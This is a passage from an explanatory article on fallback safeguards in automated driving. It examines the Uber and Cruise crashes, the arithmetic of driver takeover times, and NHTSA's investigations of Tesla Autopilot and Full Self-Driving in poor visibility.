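A car needs about 24 metres to stop from that speed. Full braking at 1.2 seconds would have nearly prevented the collision, or at least made it much slower. The waiting period used up nearly all the remaining distance.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could have served as a second channel, but Uber disabled it whenever the test software was driving. The company relied on the operator to intervene, but the operator was looking at a phone.

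Neither safe fail nor the procedural safeguard behind it worked here, although the sensors had detected enough to make a response possible. A simple obstacle channel that tracked position and movement regardless of what the object was would have kept the record that the classifier discarded. Salay and Czarnecki proposed a similar separation between detecting obstacles and recognising pedestrians. But a single crash can't show how many dangerous false stops the waiting period had prevented, and experimental software from 2018 is poor evidence about cars on sale now.

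### San Francisco, 2023: a stop that was not the end

A driverless car has no operator to take over, so its last resort is usually to stop. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state the car should reach. Stopping in the lane is simple but may cause a crash on a fast road, so many systems try to pull over first.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to change how they respond after a collision.

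The fallback itself caused harm. The taxi had already stopped, and it moved again based on a wrong account of what had just happened. A manoeuvre that depends on perception is a questionable remedy for a perception error, and the car should not have moved without positive evidence that nobody was underneath. But the case does not show that pulling over is generally worse than staying put. Developers would have to compare the two over many incidents, including those in which a stationary car blocks an ambulance or is hit from behind.

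### Handing over to a driver

A handover works only through a person, which makes it a procedural safeguard as well as a form of safe fail. It also takes time. If the monitor needs t₁ seconds to recognise the problem and alert the driver, and the driver needs t₂ seconds to respond, the car requires a distance of:

v · (t₁ + t₂) + v² / (2a)

At 110 km/h, the vehicle needs about 180 metres to stop, assuming one second for the monitor, three for the driver and the same braking as before. If visibility in the fog is only 100 metres, the driver will take over too late to avoid a stationary car. The vehicle would therefore have to slow down before asking the driver to take over.

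Three seconds may also be optimistic. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. They took about 2 to 26 seconds, enough for a car at that speed to travel roughly 60 to 800 metres. People who were busy with another task were slower, and their times varied more. Without an emergency they had little reason to hurry, so the long times may overstate the delay in a crisis. A safety case still has to allow for slow drivers, so it can't rely on the average time.

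*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. People took control faster when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device, and when they could hear or feel the alert instead of only seeing it.

Another approach is to show drivers continuously how confident the system is, so that they can prepare to take over. Helldin and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 59 drivers in a simulated snowstorm. Those who saw the display took over faster when necessary, trusted the system less, and spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away is reasonable if the display is right, but if the network is confident and wrong, the display gives drivers a reason to look away just when the car is about to fail to detect someone.

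### Autopilot and drivers with their hands on the wheel

The largest body of evidence on drivers as a safeguard comes from Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, began investigating after Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier crashes. According to The Long Tail Pipe's *Tesla Autopilot under US Dept of Transportation scrutiny* (2022), a blog post that reproduces the agency's account, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact on average. Where video existed, the scene had been visible for about eight seconds.

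By August 2023 the agency had reviewed 956 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 211 of them, the front of the car struck something in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes. For 109, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Distance covered at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
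| 10 seconds or more | 19 | More than 300 metres |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 150 to 300 metres |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 60 to 150 metres |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | Less than 60 metres |

The distances are illustrative, since the cars were not all travelling at 110 km/h. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 104 metres to stop from that speed, so in more than half of these crashes the driver would have had more than enough distance to stop. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than one second before the crash or not at all.

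A sensor that detects hands on the wheel does not measure whether the driver is watching the road. In the eleven earlier collisions with detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel and met Tesla's criteria for engagement at the time, but none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact.

Graceful degradation is safe only if the driver knows which functions still work, and Autopilot's version made things worse because drivers could miss the change. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autopilot stopped steering but cruise control kept the car moving. In its detailed analysis, NHTSA found 55 crashes in which drivers seemed to have turned off the steering this way without realising it, and 43 of those crashes happened within five seconds of the steering turning off. The competing systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering and then resumed it without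 further action by the driver.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined weak controls on its use with a high degree of authority over the car, which encouraged drivers to trust it more than they should. In terms of the four strategies, the procedural safeguard failed. The crash files can't show how often it failed, because they leave out cases in which the driver noticed a hazard and braked in time. They are also incomplete because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police.

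Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to strengthen the controls. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 vehicles had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is almost 99%, but it doesn't measure how well the software works. NHTSA opened a further inquiry because of 20 crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Part of the remedy works only if the owner switches it on, and the driver can easily switch it off. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the tests found no difference between cars before and after the update in when the warnings began if the camera was covered. The 20 crashes alone don't prove that the remedy failed, since even a good remedy would not prevent every crash among two million cars.

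### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Even an attentive driver may need a warning when the cameras' view deteriorates. Tesla stopped using radar alongside its cameras from mid-2021 and introduced software to detect poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, with Full Self-Driving (FSD) in use. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

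The failure therefore began with the monitor. Without an alarm, the car did not reduce its functions or hand over control in time, and with radar gone, it had no second kind of sensor to check the cameras against. Tesla began work on an improved monitor in June 2024. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which will examine whether FSD can alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026). According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and typically precedes a recall.

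In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks for nearly every interval in the handover calculation: from when the obscuring condition comes into view to its recognition, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. It also asks why Tesla changed the warning of degraded performance from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. On the evidence that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers are likely to respond more slowly to a silent warning. NHTSA also asks about changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real problems.

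The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was performing poorly or that they had to intervene. Its letter lists public statements that could have added to the confusion. Tesla had posted that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Elon Musk had told a driver who asked about texting at the wheel that it depended on the surrounding traffic. A procedural safeguard includes what a company tells its customers, and messages like these undermine the on-screen warning.

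In July, NHTSA was still treating the defect as alleged, and it gave Tesla until 12 August to reply. The nine crashes aren't enough to calculate a crash rate without the number of miles driven in fog or glare, and gaps in Tesla's records may mean there were others. It is also unclear how many of the nine a radar would have prevented. The agency has asked Tesla for everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which may partly answer this.
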